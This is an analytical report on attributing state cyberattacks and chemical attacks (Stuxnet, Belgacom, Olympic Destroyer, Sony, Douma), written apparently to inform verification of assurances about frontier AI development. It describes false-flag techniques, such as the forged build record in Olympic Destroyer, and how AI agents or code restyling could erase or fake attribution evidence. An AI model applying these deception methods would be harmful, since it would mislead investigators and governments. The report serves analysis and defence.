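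Stuxnet's code did not identify its makers, and the researchers who dissected it reached no conclusion about who was responsible. There were few suspects, because the worm was fifty times the size of an ordinary one and could only have interested someone who wanted to damage Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2012, American officials talked to reporters, and Sanger wrote that the United States and Israel had developed the worm and that Presidents Bush and Obama had approved the attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) noted that weekend that the Washington Post had published a similar report, also citing officials.

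Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to Stuxnet. The closest thing to confirmation came from the American leak investigation. In 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general who had helped present the plan to Bush, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters. He denied being their original source, and Obama pardoned him the following January. Iran went through more than two and a half years of secret attacks, then waited two more years for a credible account of who was behind them, and it never got an admission it could take to court.

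### A failing mail server in Brussels

Belgacom, now Proximus, is Belgium's largest telecommunications company and is majority state-owned. Its customers included the European Commission, the European Parliament and NATO. In the summer of 2012, one of its email servers in Brussels began to malfunction, and staff took this for a routine fault. When the problem returned in June 2013, the company's security experts looked more closely and found malware disguised as Microsoft software, according to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018). The Belgian technology magazine Computable, citing the newspaper De Tijd, reported that the intruders had by then been active for about two and a half years.

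Belgian police, two intelligence services and the Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the Belgacom breach together. The intruders had copied data out during office hours, when it blended into normal traffic, and had encrypted it so well that the investigators never learned exactly what they took. In late August the malware deleted itself within minutes, but the investigators had already made copies.

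Investigators of the Belgacom breach followed the stolen data to rented servers in India, Indonesia, Romania and the Netherlands. The rental companies handed over the customers' names, addresses and payment records, but the customers did not exist. One address, in Germany, was a theatre. Some payments led to prepaid cards that someone had bought anonymously in Kent and elsewhere in Britain. A few investigators suspected the NSA, because the malware resembled Stuxnet.

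Then, in September 2013, Der Spiegel published documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes the magazine's description of a top-secret presentation by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the presentation, GCHQ called the project "Operation Socialist" and gave its aim as "better exploitation of Belgacom". GCHQ had lured Belgacom engineers to a fake LinkedIn page, infected their computers, and used their access to reach the most sensitive parts of the network.

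The leak also gave new meaning to evidence the Belgians already had. Their copies of the malware contained the words "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride". On their own, these words could have come from any programmer, but Snowden's files listed them as names for a hacking tool that GCHQ and the NSA used. This match was the strongest evidence in the case because it linked a document of uncertain legal standing to code from Belgacom's machines.

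### An inquiry without defendants

Belgian law enforcement did not treat the leaked files as direct evidence, because newspapers had published them partly redacted and no one had given the police the originals. Investigators discussed asking Snowden to testify that the documents were authentic, but a senior prosecutor thought this would do too much diplomatic damage. Snowden was in Russia, and Belgium needed American help to track suspected terrorists. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to help, saying it did not investigate member states.

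Britain is not publicly known to have given Belgian investigators any useful help. They had traced the remote installation of the malware to three internet addresses in the UK, and asked Britain who was behind the companies that held them. According to a confidential prosecutors' report leaked to the newspaper De Standaard in 2018, Britain declined because answering could endanger its "sovereignty, security and public order". Hope, in *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*, says that the prosecutors saw GCHQ as the main actor and accused it of trying to sabotage their inquiry. Computable describes the finding more cautiously, saying that GCHQ was at the very least involved.

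GCHQ was no more forthcoming with the European Parliament, which invited its director to a hearing in October 2013. The British ambassador to the EU replied by letter that intelligence was a matter for each member state and outside the Union's powers, and that Britain's consistent policy was not to comment on it (Cunliffe, 2013). An assuring state could give a restraining state nearly the same reply.

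Hope reported in *New evidence that hacking of Proximus was work of British intelligence* that the prosecutors advised dropping the case because they lacked admissible evidence against particular people. The inquiry ended without a prosecution. In 2013 the prime minister, Elio di Rupo, had promised "the appropriate steps" if high-level involvement by a foreign state was confirmed, but no public penalty followed. Dawn (2018) quotes an official saying that Britain had acted on Washington's behalf. That might help explain Belgium's caution, although other accounts of the report mention only close cooperation between the two agencies.

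A government may not know whether its own agencies consented to an operation against it. In 2016 Alexander De Croo, Belgium's telecoms minister, publicly wondered whether the country's intelligence services had given Britain permission to hack Belgacom. Nobody has produced evidence that they did. But any state that shares intelligence with its assuring state could face the same doubt, and the accused state would have reason to encourage it. The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing that only a written waiver from a named minister counts as consent.

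The prosecutors needed an individual to charge. Belgium could instead have complained against Britain as a state, since GCHQ is a state organ, but international law does not clearly forbid spying, so Belgium would have had no definite rule to invoke. A written promise would have supplied one, but Belgium would still have had a reason to hold back, because it needed the help of the countries it would have been accusing.

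Belgium at least learned enough to defend itself. Belgacom spent around €50 million on better security and hired hackers to test its networks. Even so, people familiar with the clean-up told The Intercept (2015) that they believed parts of the malware were still there.

### Relying on leaks

Technical faults led to the discovery of both operations, and insiders revealed who was responsible. Neither target government's investigators could have proved that from the machines alone. In an interview with The Intercept (2015), Snowden called his files "smoking-gun attribution" for an attack on critical infrastructure, and he was right that such proof is very rare. Belgium was lucky that he began leaking in the same month that Belgacom found the malware.

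No state can count on that kind of luck. American and British newspapers can publish secrets that a Chinese newspaper could not, so a promise from Washington or London may be a little easier to check than one from Beijing. But Chinese secrets sometimes leak too. In February 2024, someone posted internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on a public website, and the files described its work for Chinese security agencies.

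AI could make useful leaks rarer. Stuxnet needed programmers in two countries and centrifuge tests at several American national laboratories, and any of the people involved might have talked. If AI agents take over much of the programming and planning, a few officers could run a similar operation, with fewer colleagues who might leak it for reasons of conscience. But the officers would depend on computer systems that keep records.

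Leaked documents have another weakness as proof because an enemy can forge them, just as the hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues in their code. The Belgacom files are convincing because they match traces that the investigators had collected independently. A victim that has kept its logs and copies of the malware can make the same check when a document surfaces years later. Without those copies, the Belgians could not have connected the name "Warriorpride" to anything on their own network.

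A non-use assurance could also encourage insiders to come forward. For example, the assuring state might agree not to prosecute officials who report a breach to a joint commission. Intelligence services would resist this strongly, because the same channel would expose operations that the promise allows. American prosecutors charged both Snowden and Cartwright, which suggests that officials who come forward without such protection risk prosecution.

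### How long intruders go unnoticed

Two and a half years is a long time by the standards of ordinary hacking. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, now part of Google, investigated in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. For espionage the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, and in the rest they learned from someone else, such as the police or another company.

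Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who stay longer, often by hiding in devices such as routers that standard monitoring software does not cover. Some intruders using the BRICKSTORM back door stayed for nearly 400 days. Victims that had deleted their logs after 90 days, as many organisations do, could no longer establish how the intruder had got in. A restraining state that wants to be able to prove a breach should keep its logs for years, which costs little compared with almost any other precaution.

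Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, lasted longer still, even though the United States has the best-funded cyber defences in the world. US agencies saw signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of a joint advisory by the United States and its allies.

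Averages like Mandiant's also leave out every intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose spies break into 100 networks and the victims eventually discover 60 of the intrusions, after a median of 122 days. Victims have then found only 30 of the 100 within 122 days. The median for all 100 is the time it takes to find the fiftieth, which must be longer. If victims only ever discover 45, the true median does not exist, because more than half of the intrusions are never found, but the published figure could still be 122 days. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who leave a trial early, but they know how many have left, whereas nobody knows how many intruders are still inside.

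The stealthiest operations are the most likely to be missing from the known cases, and a state that is breaking a promise has a strong reason to hide what it does. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of Fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005 that spread through networks and quietly altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that a state almost certainly built the tool, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran years before Stuxnet. An engineer who got slightly wrong simulation results would have suspected the model or the input data long before suspecting sabotage.

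SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* notes that Fast16's name had already appeared in a leak of NSA tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The leak alone did not reveal what the tool had done. The attack was not publicly explained for two decades, and until then the operation appeared in no one's statistics. A restraining state has more reason to fear this kind of sabotage than a blackout, because an incorrect result at a research institute does not prompt an inquiry.

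### When others distrust the accuser

In April 2011 Gholamreza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation, correctly blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet, more than a year before newspapers did. Many Western analysts already suspected the two countries, but his accusation added little evidence because Iran would have blamed them whoever was responsible.

China is far more powerful than Iran but has the same difficulty. It used to issue only general denials of American hacking accusations and rarely described specific attacks on its own networks. But in September 2022, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of "tens of thousands" of attacks, including one on a public research university, as Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they described as NSA agents and accused them of hacking the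 Asian Winter Games held there two months earlier.

China's Ministry of State Security made the most serious accusation in October 2025, when it said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time and supplies it to banks, power companies and the military. The NSA allegedly began exploiting flaws in employees' mobile phones on 25 March 2022, according to Security Affairs' *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority*. It then allegedly used 42 hacking tools against the centre's networks and tried to get into a ground-based timing system. The ministry said the aim was to prepare to "disable and sabotage" this system, according to The Record. If that is true, the operation was an American counterpart to Volt Typhoon.

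*China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called the evidence "conclusive". But the ministry's announcement included none, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. China's computer emergency response team gave more detail in a technical analysis, which likened one of the tools to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The resemblance is weak evidence of NSA involvement, since the code had been public for eight years.

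Outsiders already had reasons to doubt China's charge that the NSA had hacked its time centre. Dakota Cary, an analyst at SentinelOne, had argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations mostly recycled leaked American documents and offered little technical evidence that others could check. China's virus centre had also claimed that American agencies and companies invented Volt Typhoon, which few people outside China believe. The charge about the time centre is still plausible, because the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks and a military rival's time service is an obvious target.

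An accuser's reputation strongly affects how much its complaint should persuade a neutral government, even among accusers who have the same evidence and are telling the truth. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain attack happened, and expects the alleged victim to complain 90% of the time if it did. If it also thinks this victim would complain 60% of the time without any attack, for propaganda, then a complaint should raise its estimate only to 39%. If it thinks the victim would invent a complaint just 5% of the time, its estimate should rise to 89%.

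The accused state can exploit this without disproving anything, just by reminding others that the accuser resents the bargain or is friendly with a rival power. A restraining state that wants to resume frontier AI development would have an obvious motive to invent a breach, and the assuring state would surely mention it. Belgium had the opposite problem, because its allies would probably have believed an official accusation, but making one would have done Belgium too much harm.

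An accuser can get around distrust by publishing material that sceptics can test, such as copies of the malware and server addresses. This works better when the testers have no stake in the answer, or would prefer the accusation to be false. SentinelOne is an American company, so its finding that Fast16 probably came from the United States is more persuasive than the same finding from a Chinese ministry would be. However, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, praises the technical work but argues that the timing of its publication served American psychological warfare in the Middle East.

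Small states can seldom count on a company from the assuring state to make their case. They could turn to an international investigating body. They could also build a reputation for honesty in advance by publishing the results of every serious inquiry, including those that find a faulty relay or a careless employee. If a government has publicly cleared the assuring state of several blackouts, people will more easily believe the government when it accuses that state of causing one.

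## The 2018 Winter Olympics attack and evidence planted to blame another state

An honest government can still accuse the wrong country if the attacker has planted false evidence. Russian military intelligence almost certainly tried this tactic, called a false flag, at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, by making its malware look like North Korea's. Researchers exposed the forgery within a month, but the United States and Britain took more than two and a half years to officially blame Russia.

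### The opening ceremony

On 9 February 2018, around the start of the opening ceremony, malware began restarting computers that supported the Games and locking their users out. Wi-Fi failed for reporters, display monitors went dark, and the Games website went down. Many spectators could not print their tickets, so there were empty seats in the stadium. At a nearby ski resort, the malware stopped the lifts and gates. It compromised thousands of computers belonging to the organising committee and one of its contractors, according to a later US Department of Justice indictment. Administrators isolated the malware and replaced the affected machines before it could do more harm.

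Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. On each computer it collected passwords, built a new copy of itself that included them, and used them to log in to the next machine. Another component deleted files and disabled the system. Every copy carried the passwords and machine names gathered so far, so the Russian security company Kaspersky could reconstruct the worm's path, as it explained in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* on its research blog, Securelist. The worm had started from at least three places, including the server that ran the resort's ski lifts.

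Kaspersky had less success in tracing the people behind the attack. The attackers had used a server in Argentina, which someone using a Norwegian address had bought through a Bulgarian reseller. That address belonged to a service that hides its customers' locations. A related web domain had Swedish contact details. Kaspersky followed the email address behind the domain to a small network in Kazakhstan but could trace it no further.

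### Three countries in two weeks

The organisers confirmed the attack but would not say who was responsible. Within days, security companies began to publish clues that pointed to three different countries.

Russia was an early suspect because the malware deleted backups and logs much as NotPetya, the destructive Russian malware of 2017, had done. But those techniques had been public for months. On 12 February the Israeli company Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by one of these groups, but that tool was itself based on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. A better clue was a function for generating encryption keys, which Intezer had previously seen only in malware from APT10, the Chinese group that broke into service providers.

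Other similarities pointed to the Lazarus group, the North Korean hackers whom US officials blame for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* called the resemblances trivial but consistent, and the company declined to name a culprit. Microsoft said it had found a known exploit in the malware, then withdrew the claim a few days later. Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, found unused fragments of a similar exploit in the code and suspected the malware's author had left them as a trap.

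On 24 February, the Washington Post reported that anonymous US officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the South China Morning Post's version of the story, *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018), the officials said the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. They were probably right, but Schneier (2018), in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, pointed out that the claim was impossible to verify because the evidence was classified. He also doubted that Russia was only taking revenge for its doping ban, since hackers who posed as North Koreans might instead have wanted to cause trouble between the two Koreas and the United States.

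Most of these observations about the code were accurate, and most of the companies avoided naming a state. But a government under pressure to respond could have found support for accusing any of the three countries.

### How Kaspersky exposed the forgery

The strongest clue against North Korea was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools attach to nearly every program they build. The record lists the tools used to build the program and how many components each one produced. Microsoft has never officially documented it, and few people look at it. Two projects rarely have identical lists, so investigators can sometimes use the record as a fingerprint.

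The record in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from Lazarus malware. Kaspersky's automated comparison system found no other file with the same record. But Kaspersky's researchers saw reasons to doubt that Lazarus was responsible. Lazarus protected its hidden code with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". North Korea also had little reason to ruin the ceremony, because Kim Jong Un's sister was attending it.

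The researchers therefore compared the packing list with the program itself, as they describe on Securelist. The list came from a program built with tools from the late 1990s. But the wiping component referred to Windows software that did not exist when those tools came out, and it started up in a way that only the 2010 version of the tools produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different list. Someone had copied the list from Lazarus malware and attached it to an unrelated program.

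A second copy of the wiping component, which had a genuine packing list, supported this conclusion. Someone uploaded it on the day of the attack from France, where one of the breached contractors has its headquarters. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before shutdown from this copy. If its time stamp is accurate, they built it shortly after the attack on the resort's hotels began. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to forge the packing list.

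A forger has to make a false clue agree with all the other evidence, including evidence the forger does not control or has overlooked. In this attack, the forged record contradicted the program it was attached to, the attackers' other habits and a second copy of their malware, but investigators who had only the record would have had no reason to doubt it.

Kaspersky gave two accounts of how close it came to being fooled. According to its press release, *The Olympic False Flag*, the match and other similarities led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. In the technical post, the researchers say the match had seemed too good to be true from the beginning.

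Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk was certain that someone had planted the fingerprint but did not know who had carried out the attack, SBS reported. The attackers had used some of the same commercial services as Sofacy, a Russian group also called Fancy Bear, but Kaspersky wondered whether someone was framing Sofacy too. Once investigators find one planted clue, they have to suspect the others, including the genuine ones, so an attacker benefits from a false flag even after it is exposed. The Cipher Brief argues that such operations are often meant to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, more than to fool intelligence services.

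Kaspersky was in an awkward position as a Russian company. Five months before the Games, the US government had ordered federal agencies to remove its software, and now Kaspersky had cleared North Korea without accusing Russia. But it published identifiers for both copies of the wiping component, so its rivals could get the same files and repeat the analysis.

### The indictment of October 2020

On 19 October 2020, US prosecutors announced charges against six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, the unit behind NotPetya. They alleged that in the months before the Games the hackers had studied Lazarus malware to imitate it. They accused two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. Shortly after releasing it, the hackers allegedly logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.

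Britain accused the same unit that day. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more, and said that the hackers had posed as both North Koreans and Chinese.

The indictment gives a much fuller account than the anonymous briefing of February 2018, but readers must still take similar things on trust. Prosecutors do not explain how they know which officer wrote which component, or what someone looked up on a server in Moscow. Such details suggest somebody had access to the GRU's own systems or records. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) notes that the defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty. A trial is unlikely while they stay in Russia.

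According to the indictment, the hackers acted in response to the suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee on 5 December 2017, but had already begun preparing deceptive emails in early November and the destructive attack on 4 December. The doping dispute was three years old by then, so they may have expected the suspension.

South Korea hosted the Games and was the main victim, but the United States made the most detailed public case. It had help from the governments of South Korea, Ukraine, Georgia, New Zealand and Britain, and from Google, Facebook, Twitter and Cisco.

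A third country that wants a non-use assurance to fail could stage a false flag by attacking the restraining state and planting evidence that points to the assuring state. The assuring state could also break its promise and plant evidence that points to a rival. In the first case, a restraining state that restarted its AI programme two weeks after the attack might learn years later that it had punished the wrong country. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that several laboratories, including one chosen by the accused state, will receive copies of the malware and try to refute the accusation before anyone takes a step that is hard to reverse. In Pyeongchang, people who looked for contradictions in the evidence exposed the forgery within four weeks.

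### Sony Pictures: a probably correct accusation that experts doubted

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment and leaked its films, emails and employee records. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. On 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack became known, the FBI blamed the North Korean government (Krebs, 2014).

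In the US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three reasons for attributing the attack on Sony to North Korea. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, encryption and way of deleting data. It contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools were also similar to those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

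Many security experts were unconvinced. Marc Rogers, a security researcher, argued that code from earlier attacks had leaked and that other hackers also used the internet addresses. The security company Norse suspected a former Sony employee. The hackers' first emails to Sony executives had demanded money without mentioning the film, which seemed more typical of criminals than of a government offended by it. North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the United States refused.

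The attack on the Olympics later showed that the sceptics' doubts were reasonable. Olympic Destroyer also contained wiping code like North Korea's and resembled the tools used in an earlier North Korean attack, and US officials said the hackers had used North Korean internet addresses. Someone who applied the FBI's three published tests to the Pyeongchang attack could easily have blamed the wrong country. Nobody has shown that anyone forged evidence in the Sony case, but the evidence published in December 2014 could not rule out forgery.

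The following month, FBI director James Comey said that the hackers had sometimes been careless and connected directly from addresses that only North Korea used. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If so, American officials had good evidence for their confidence, but could not easily share it. Confirming the access would have helped North Korea cut it off, and would also have raised the question of why nobody had warned Sony.

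American prosecutors made a much stronger public case in 2018. On 6 September, they announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) includes a supporting statement from an FBI agent that is more than 170 pages long. Investigators used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

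The agent argues mainly from connections between those accounts. Park worked for Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government, and spent some time between 2011 and 2013 in Dalian, China, where the company's programmers did ordinary work for paying clients. He used his real name in some of the company's email accounts. Those accounts had many links to others in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", who was apparently invented. One of the Kim accounts had been used on the same computer as, or to register, at least three other accounts that the hackers used against several targets, including Sony and Bangladesh's central bank.

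This evidence is harder to fake than a resemblance in code. A forger would have had to set up the right accounts years before the attack, use them for plausible business, and make the login records of several companies agree. The IELR Blog's *U.S. Unseals Criminal Complaint Against N. Korean Programmer for Cyber Attacks* notes that such detail makes charges more credible. Still, the agent only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and no defence lawyer has tested his account.

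The evidence was also available mainly because the hackers had used American email and social media services, which must comply with American warrants. A restraining state would have to request such records, and if the United States were the assuring state, the request would go to the government suspected of the attack. A non-use assurance could require each side to order its companies to preserve account records as soon as the other reports an attack, and to release them to an investigator both sides have agreed on.

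Publishing evidence can help forgers even when it exposes no spies. The Olympic hackers could copy Lazarus's wiping code and file names partly because researchers at BAE Systems had described them after the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. A victim that publishes every technical trace helps others check its accusation, but also shows the next forger what to imitate. Publishing account and payment records carries less of this risk, because copying them requires control of someone else's systems.

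### What AI removes from the evidence

The people behind both attacks left traces through carelessness, haste or habit. *Synthetic APTs* and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) both argue that such clues will fade as rival hackers hand their work to the same AI models. Hackers could also tell a model to write in the style of another known group.

Lohn expects other evidence to survive, including governments' motives, communications between commanders, and movements of money and stolen data. Investigators can also trace the servers used to control an attack, but an agent working alone inside the victim's network may never contact one. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and they rest on reasoning about likely effects rather than an experiment.

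Researchers have tested one part of the problem, identifying programmers by their style. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam et al., 2015) used entries to a Google programming contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so differences between entries mostly reflect the author. The software picked the right programmer out of 1,600 in 94% of cases. Investigators of an intrusion usually have only the finished program, not its source code. In a 2018 follow-up study of finished programs, accuracy was up to 96% with 100 candidates and 83% with 600. At 83%, investigators would name the wrong person about one time in six, even if nobody was trying to deceive them.

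Deception can make these methods useless. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes a tool that rewrites a program's style without changing its function. In tests on code by 204 programmers, it reduced the accuracy of two leading identification methods from over 88% to 1%. It could also imitate a chosen programmer's style, as someone might do in a false flag attack. The tool did not use a modern language model, which can restyle code on request.

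Language models can also help identify who wrote a piece of code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models one known sample from each candidate and asked them to match new code to its author. The best accuracy was 65% among 500 C++ programmers and 68.7% among 686 Java programmers, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing. The models also showed some resistance to attempts to mislead them.

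All these tests are easier than a real investigation. The researchers knew that the true author was among the candidates, and they usually worked with code written by one person. A state's malware may have a dozen authors, none of whom has published anything. If a model wrote the code, identifying the model would not show who was using it. On this evidence, coding style can suggest where to look, but it should count for little in an accusation against a state.

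AI may help investigators more by connecting different kinds of evidence. Lohn suggests that it could search far more data than people can and build a case before public anger fades, rather than months or years later. Tracing links among 1,000 accounts for the 2018 complaint took a large team years, and much of that work consists of comparing records. But AI can compare only the records a government has, so a restraining state would still need cooperation from foreign companies.

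AI could also catch forgeries like the one in Pyeongchang by checking every malware sample for a record of build tools that doesn't match its code. But the attackers could run the same check before releasing their malware, and an AI agent would be less likely to leave the forged record out of a second copy. Investigators also shouldn't rely on automated matching alone. In 2018 Kaspersky's automated system found a perfect match with Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Its researchers rejected that match partly because they knew a North Korean delegation was at the opening ceremony, which made a North Korean attack less plausible.

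AI agents could provide a new kind of evidence. Lohn points out that if defenders captured an attacking agent, they could run it in a test environment to see when it would do damage. That might help distinguish spying from preparation for sabotage, which is difficult with ordinary malware. The agent's behavior in these tests would be weaker evidence of who sent it, because an attacker who expects the agent to be caught can give it another country's language, habits and apparent goals.

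## Chemical weapons in Syria: an international body that names the violator

After the attacks on Sony and the Winter Olympics, other governments had to decide how far they trusted American investigators. Victims of chemical weapons can turn to a less partisan investigator, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which answers to the 193 states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 2019, an OPCW team has been identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria. The team is probably the closest existing model for a body that could investigate a broken non-use assurance.

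### Investigators who could not say who did it

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the city and reached the sites within days, but the UN Secretary-General had authorised them to establish only whether chemical weapons had been used. They reported clear evidence of sarin rockets but did not say who had fired them. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under threat of American air strikes, and promised to give up its arsenal. When reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) created a Fact-Finding Mission, which also had no authority to identify the attacker.

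In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to name the perpetrators. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, had voted to create the mechanism, but in October 2017 it vetoed an extension of the mandate, two days before the finding on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November. Reports of chemical attacks then rose sharply in early 2018. Analysts whom the OPCW consulted saw a possible connection, though the Syrian army had also started a major offensive around that time.

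Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify perpetrators in Syria, and the new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. Russia still says the members had no power to create it.

The assuring state in an AI bargain would probably be the United States or China, and both have a veto in the Security Council. If the investigating body depended on the Council to renew its mandate, that state might veto the renewal after the first finding it disliked. The parties would do better to create the body in the agreement and fix its budget and term before anyone is accused of a breach.

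### How the team builds a case

The team investigates only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has already found to have happened or to be likely. It cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. It names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" for doing so. This is the usual standard for international inquiries and is lower than the one a criminal court applies. The team leaves any formal ruling that a state has broken the Convention to the OPCW's member states.

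Physical samples go through the most elaborate procedures. Inspectors number and seal each sample and record everyone who handles it. The OPCW's own laboratory checks the seals, divides the samples and sends portions to two outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. It also sends control samples, some with the suspect chemical and some without, to detect whether a laboratory reports chlorine in samples that contain none. A government that distrusts one laboratory can compare its results with the other's.

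The team also interviews witnesses, preferably in person, and never relies on remote interviews alone. It checks the location and metadata of photographs and videos, examines the remains of munitions, and collects records from people on the ground who log passing aircraft. It then lists the rival explanations, including those of the accused government, and looks for evidence that fits only one of them.

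### Douma

The team's most disputed case is an attack on Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta. Talks on the rebels' surrender broke down on 6 April 2018. The next evening, 43 people died in and around one apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof, and another on a bed in a nearby building.

The Fact-Finding Mission reached the two buildings two weeks later. Its 2019 report concluded that the chemical was probably chlorine gas and acknowledged signs of tampering at the site, but did not name a culprit, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. The identification team's January 2023 report concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders (OPCW (2023)). Syria had refused to let the team in, so investigators worked mainly from the mission's samples, 66 witness statements and almost 80,000 computer simulations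 of falling cylinders.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, but it reacts with wood, concrete and cloth and leaves new compounds behind. Household bleach leaves some of the same compounds, so someone could in theory have staged the attack by dousing the rooms with it. But concrete from the room under the roof cylinder contained tetrachlorophenol, which chlorine gas can produce at high concentrations and bleach is not known to produce. Some wood preservatives also contain it, though always alongside a related compound that was missing here. The traces were strongest near the cylinder and weaker in the street, as they would be if gas had leaked from the roof.

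Conifer wood in both buildings contained a pair of compounds that together indicate chlorine gas. Chemists learned of this link only through the investigation of the Douma attack. Anyone staging the scene would have had to plant evidence that nobody yet knew how to interpret, in wood that inspectors might never have collected. Planting one consistent record is much easier, and the forgers of Olympic Destroyer failed to do it.

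Witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:38. In about the same half-hour, observers saw five Mi-8/17 helicopters leave Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, and five circle over Douma. Only Syrian and Russian aircraft were using that airspace.

Attributing the helicopters to Syria is the weakest part of the argument, because Russia flew the same type and had forces at Dumayr. The team had no conclusive evidence that anyone but the Syrian air force had flown the five helicopters. It also believed that a Syrian squadron of seven was based at Dumayr, and had earlier found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on two other towns. This reasoning relies partly on past behavior, like the arguments that pointed to North Korea after the Olympics, but it is more convincing here because a forger can copy code much more easily than obtain a squadron of helicopters.

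The team could not establish who gave the order. Two sources said that Souheil al-Hassan, the commander of the elite Tiger Forces, had asked for chlorine munitions that evening, but the team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. It also could not tell whether one or two helicopters had carried the cylinders. These gaps did not affect the finding against Syria, because an air force is an organ of the state whoever gives it orders.

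### The Syrian and Russian objections

Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in rebel areas, had staged the attack with Western support. The team asked both governments for evidence. Syria did not answer, and Russia replied that the team had no legal basis.

Russia also objected that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire, whereas the damage at the second building implied a drop from below 1,000 metres. The team answered that these helicopters could fly lower, and that they had flown after sunset, when they were harder to hit. It had asked both governments for their flight data and received none. The team's answer is plausible, but flight data would have been stronger evidence.

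The cylinder on the bed looked suspicious to many people because it lay to one side of the hole through which it had supposedly fallen. In 2019 someone leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, who thought it more probable that people had placed both cylinders by hand. The identification team asked two specialists who were new to the case. They found that the hole was large enough and that the cylinder could have bounced off the floor onto the bed. Their findings remove the objection without proving that the cylinder fell, so the chemical evidence matters more.

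Both governments argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless because Syria was already winning. But the rebels agreed to surrender within hours, and people familiar with the negotiations told the team that the attack had strongly influenced them.

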